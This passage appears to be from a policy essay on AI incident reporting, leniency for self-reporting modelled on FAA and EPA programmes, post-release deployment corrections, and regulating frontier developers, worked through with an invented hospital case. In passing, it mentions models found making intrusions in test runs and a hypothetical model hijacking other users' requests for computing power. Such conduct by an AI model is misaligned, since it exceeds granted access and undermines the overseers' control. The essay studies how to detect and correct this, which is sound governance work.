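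Many problems are visible only to the people who work with a system, who may have caused those problems themselves. To encourage them to report, American aviation has NASA receive the reports instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots who break its rules. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to take part.

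The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which covers drones. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The violation must also be inadvertent, according to *Safety reports by drone pilots encouraged*, from the pilots' association AOPA. The reporter keeps a strip of paper that is the only proof of who filed the report. NASA (2021) has promoted the system as a model for other fields.

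An AI version would need a different limit, because an employee who connects an unapproved agent to work systems usually knows that nobody approved it. A rule that covered only inadvertent violations would protect almost no one. The rule could protect people who failed to ask permission, but not those who sold data or concealed an injury. Some people would go unpunished for knowingly breaking a rule, but without that protection they would probably say nothing and the agent would keep running.

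Incident reports are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. According to FlightGlobal, investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport, or about 13 a day. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA did not analyse its safety data sufficiently or act on recommendations from local controllers.

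According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the FAA had mostly reviewed events before the crash one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. An office that collects AI incidents should therefore be required to look for patterns, and to publish its response by a deadline once similar reports pass a set number.

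Fear of retaliation is an even bigger obstacle at AI developers, where employees may be the only people who know about a dangerous internal model. A law can forbid retaliation without burdening honest employers much, as California's SB 53 does in some cases. Angelucci and Han suggest also giving employers a reason to want reports. In their theoretical model, the authorities reduce an employer's penalty when one of its employees reports the misconduct, so employers who tolerate misconduct start to encourage reports. The reduction has to be partial, because full amnesty would remove the employer's reason to prevent the misconduct.

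### Does leniency improve compliance?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a similar bargain. A company that breaks environmental law can owe a penalty for the seriousness of the violation, plus whatever it gained by breaking the law. Under its Audit Policy, EPA cancels the penalty for seriousness if the company meets nine conditions. The company must, for example, find the violation through its own systematic checks, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60 days. If it meets every condition except systematic checking, EPA cuts that penalty by 75%. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify, and neither do repeat violations at the same site within three years.

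When EPA reduces a penalty because a company reported its own violation, it can still collect what the company gained. An AI regulator could use the same power against firms that release products too early because they expect nothing worse than an order to fix them. But taking back the gain also makes reporting less attractive. Suppose a developer earns an extra $2 million by releasing a product before it meets a safety rule, and the penalty is $10 million. If it reports itself and the regulator waives the full penalty, it pays $2 million. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of getting caught, it can expect to pay 10% of $12 million, or $1.2 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above one in six. If the regulator waives only 75% of the penalty, the chance has to be above 37.5%.

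Several studies have tested whether these bargains reduce pollution. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. Some states gave companies that reported their own violations limited immunity, which reduced their penalties, and others gave them complete immunity. Many also gave companies "privilege", which stops regulators from using most of a company's audit documents as evidence against it. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, while complete immunity increased both. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), confirms the results for privilege and complete immunity. Critics who say that amnesty rewards rule-breaking therefore seem to be right about complete immunity, but not about smaller concessions.

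The benefit also depends on the company's record. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities that had committed to police themselves under EPA's policy. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But only facilities with clean records showed the improvement. The final version (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that companies that reported themselves and committed to self-policing improved. An AI regulator could reasonably inspect a hospital less often if it reported its first unapproved agent, but not if it had a history of leaks.

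Companies may mostly report minor problems. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares all 551 companies that used EPA's policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that had broken environmental law. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and companies tended to use it for violations of reporting rules, not for serious emissions. The study also found no evidence that inspections led more companies to use the policy, which casts doubt on the idea that companies carefully weigh the consequences of reporting against the risk of getting caught. If AI companies behave the same way, self-reporting will help fill the register but uncover few dangerous models.

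Companies still use the policy. In fiscal 2025, EPA received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities, according to its *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026). But the threat of enforcement behind the policy may be weakening. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counts 16 civil lawsuits for 2025, down from 67 for 2021 and 127 for 2013. EPA says it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, but most of these were not lawsuits, and some may have begun years earlier.

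A company can't report problems it hasn't looked for, and it may prefer not to look. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) therefore proposes that fines depend on how hard a company investigated itself. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only by searching its old test runs. If a regulator fined Anthropic for those intrusions and ignored a developer that had never searched, other companies would have a reason not to search.

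Leniency can also encourage companies to report some violations while committing others. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* finds, in a theoretical model, that the promise of lighter future enforcement makes companies check for accidental violations and disclose more of them. Under reasonable conditions, though, companies may check and disclose instead of obeying rules they could choose to obey. An AI developer might report small faults to earn goodwill while knowingly skipping an expensive safety test. Reporting those faults should not reduce its penalty for skipping the test.

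### Restricting and repairing systems

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what the developer of a closed model can do about a danger it discovers after release. The developer can ban particular users, limit access to approved users, or cap how often people use the model. It can also filter the model's answers, stop the model from using tools, or forbid high-stakes uses. Shutting the model down is the most drastic choice because it affects everyone who relies on it.

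The developer has to prepare these measures before release. O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to write down which events trigger a response, who decides, and what customers will use instead of the model. In one example, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and returns everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's use of an older model to answer Fable 5's blocked requests is a milder version of this.

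The plan also has to work at night. In another of their examples, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power, and the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the plan authorizes the team to do so. Staff may still misjudge an alarm, as OpenAI's did in June 2026, so a plan should also specify when they have to stop the model.

Fallbacks cost money, since someone has to keep an older system running or keep staff practiced at working without AI. O'Brien and colleagues would put fallback plans into contracts with safety-critical customers. In an emergency, contracts should also excuse the developer from its promises of uninterrupted service, so that it doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

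Even with a good plan, a regulator may hesitate to act against a product that millions of people like. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawals to become harder as more people build on a model. Politics also affects enforcement. Konisky and Teodoro (2015) argue that regulators are less strict with public agencies than with private firms, because penalising another part of government is less effective and does them more political damage.

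Regulators sometimes act against popular products, especially when they can restrict only part of one. California barred Waymo from freeways while its cars kept carrying passengers in cities. A developer that has prepared several levels of restriction gives regulators more partial measures to choose from and less excuse for doing nothing.

Repair needs money too, and the people who have to do the work often don't have it. A government could pay for an urgent AI repair and then recover the cost from the company responsible, as the US can under Superfund, its programme for cleaning up contaminated land. In fiscal 2025, the EPA secured commitments worth $714.3 million for cleanup and another $174.1 million to repay what it had already spent.

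This wouldn't work for old flaws in open-source software, because AI developers didn't cause them and the volunteers who did can't pay. A levy on AI developers would be more practical. If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws in Anthropic's November count took 20 hours to fix at $150 an hour, fixing them all would cost about $13 million, a small sum for the leading developers. The harder part would probably be finding enough engineers who know the code.

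Some types of system will prove too dangerous to correct after release, and the regulator needs a rule for when to start requiring approval for them. It might do so when a type of system has caused irreversible harm, when two repairs of the same fault have failed, or when repairs take more than six months on average, which is roughly the point at which approval did better in the earlier calculation. Waymo's freeway driving would have met the second condition in October 2026, when its second repair failed.

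If the regulator publishes the rule in advance, officials will have to explain why when they don't apply it. They shouldn't only count incident reports, because that would punish the industries that report most honestly. They should stop requiring approval for a type of system if reviewers rarely find anything wrong.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Any rule about a frontier model has to define when a changed model becomes a new one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding this problem by regulating the company instead. Its sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

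They think a threshold based on training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill from that year. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers could avoid it by not looking for those abilities. A company's spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly.

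This approach can cover internal use because the company's duties don't depend on a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might have to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous behaviour in any model it is training, storing or using. It might also have to report major decisions between those reports, which would close the gap in California's quarterly summaries. Such a law could have covered OpenAI's unreleased research prototype.

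The law could also deal with dangers that don't come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or might own both a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that could supply it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does.

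Oversight of so few companies would be affordable. Twenty inspectors at each of ten developers would total 200, compared with more than 60,000 bank examiners. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive, but don't commit to inspectors.

A company could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But regulators would probably notice, since there are so few frontier developers, and banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the spending limit. The sample law wouldn't apply to a developer that spent $200 million on a model as capable as last year's best. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might be inadequate in that case, and that they have no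 very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

### An unapproved agent in a hospital

An invented case shows how the parts of this design would work together. Staff at an American hospital have connected an AI agent to the hospital's patient records, without approval, to draft discharge letters. The agent uses a nurse's login and can read and change records. It sends the records to a closed model on an AI company's servers. The hospital finds the agent during a monthly scan, after five weeks and 1,800 letters.

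The security officer starts by saving the agent's settings, its instructions and the log of every record it opened. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a proposal from August 2026, recommends preserving evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. Deleting the agent immediately could destroy the only record of what it did.

Within an hour, the hospital cuts off the agent and gives the nurse a new login so she can still see her patients' records. Doctors go back to writing the letters themselves. The hospital can do this quickly because the doctors were still writing them five weeks ago. If the agent had managed medicine orders for two years, the hospital might have to keep it running for a few days with a pharmacist checking every order.

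Next, the hospital has to find out whether the agent hurt anyone. Checking 1,800 letters at five minutes each takes 150 hours, so doctors begin with patients whose medicines changed. They find 12 letters with a wrong dose and phone those patients, none of whom has come to serious harm. They also compare the records the agent changed with backups. American health privacy rules, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, already require a hospital to respond to security incidents, reduce the harm as far as practicable and document the outcome. The hospital asks the AI company to delete the patients' data, but it can't be sure no other copy exists.

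The hospital doesn't punish the nurse, who explains how the agent works and which colleagues used it. Nine days after the discovery, the hospital reports the case to the regulator. Under a policy like EPA's, it could avoid the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, because it found the agent through its own checks, reported it in time and caused no serious harm. It would still have to finish the repair within 60 days. If the government owned the hospital, Konisky and Teodoro's theory suggests that the regulator might treat it leniently anyway. Publishing the outcome of every case would make such favouritism easier to detect.

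The AI company then looks for other customers whose agents have the same kind of access, and warns them. If many hospitals report wrong doses, the regulator can require approval for agents that change patient records, while agents that only read records would still just need to be registered. Meanwhile, the hospital registers a new version that can't change records, and tries it on one ward with a doctor checking every letter.

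### The same agent on an open-weight model

Now suppose the agent runs on an open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. The staff downloaded it from a public website and run it on a hospital server. The hospital's own problem is slightly smaller than before, because the patients' records never left the building. But anyone else who has downloaded the model can use it to make the virus, and most of the steps that dealt with the closed model do nothing about that.

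| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model with dangerous biological ability |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent | A scan detects its connection to an AI company | Harder, because it contacts no outside company |
| Protect the hospital's patients | The hospital cuts off access and checks the letters | Still works |
| Warn other users | The AI company contacts its customers | Nobody has a complete list of users |
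| Limit what the model does | The developer filters answers for everyone | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Shut the model down | The developer ends all access | The hospital can delete only its own copy |
| Move this type of system into approval | Can cover the current model and later ones | Can stop later releases but not this one |

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan for this reason. Leniency doesn't help either, because someone who wants to make a virus won't report their copy, though the hospital may gladly report its own. Regulation would have helped only if the regulator had authority over the developer and had led it to keep the weights private.

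The regulator could still ask websites to remove the model and cloud companies to refuse to run it, which would deter some people from using it. It would also have to warn the health authorities, who could start stockpiling protective equipment in case somebody makes the virus.
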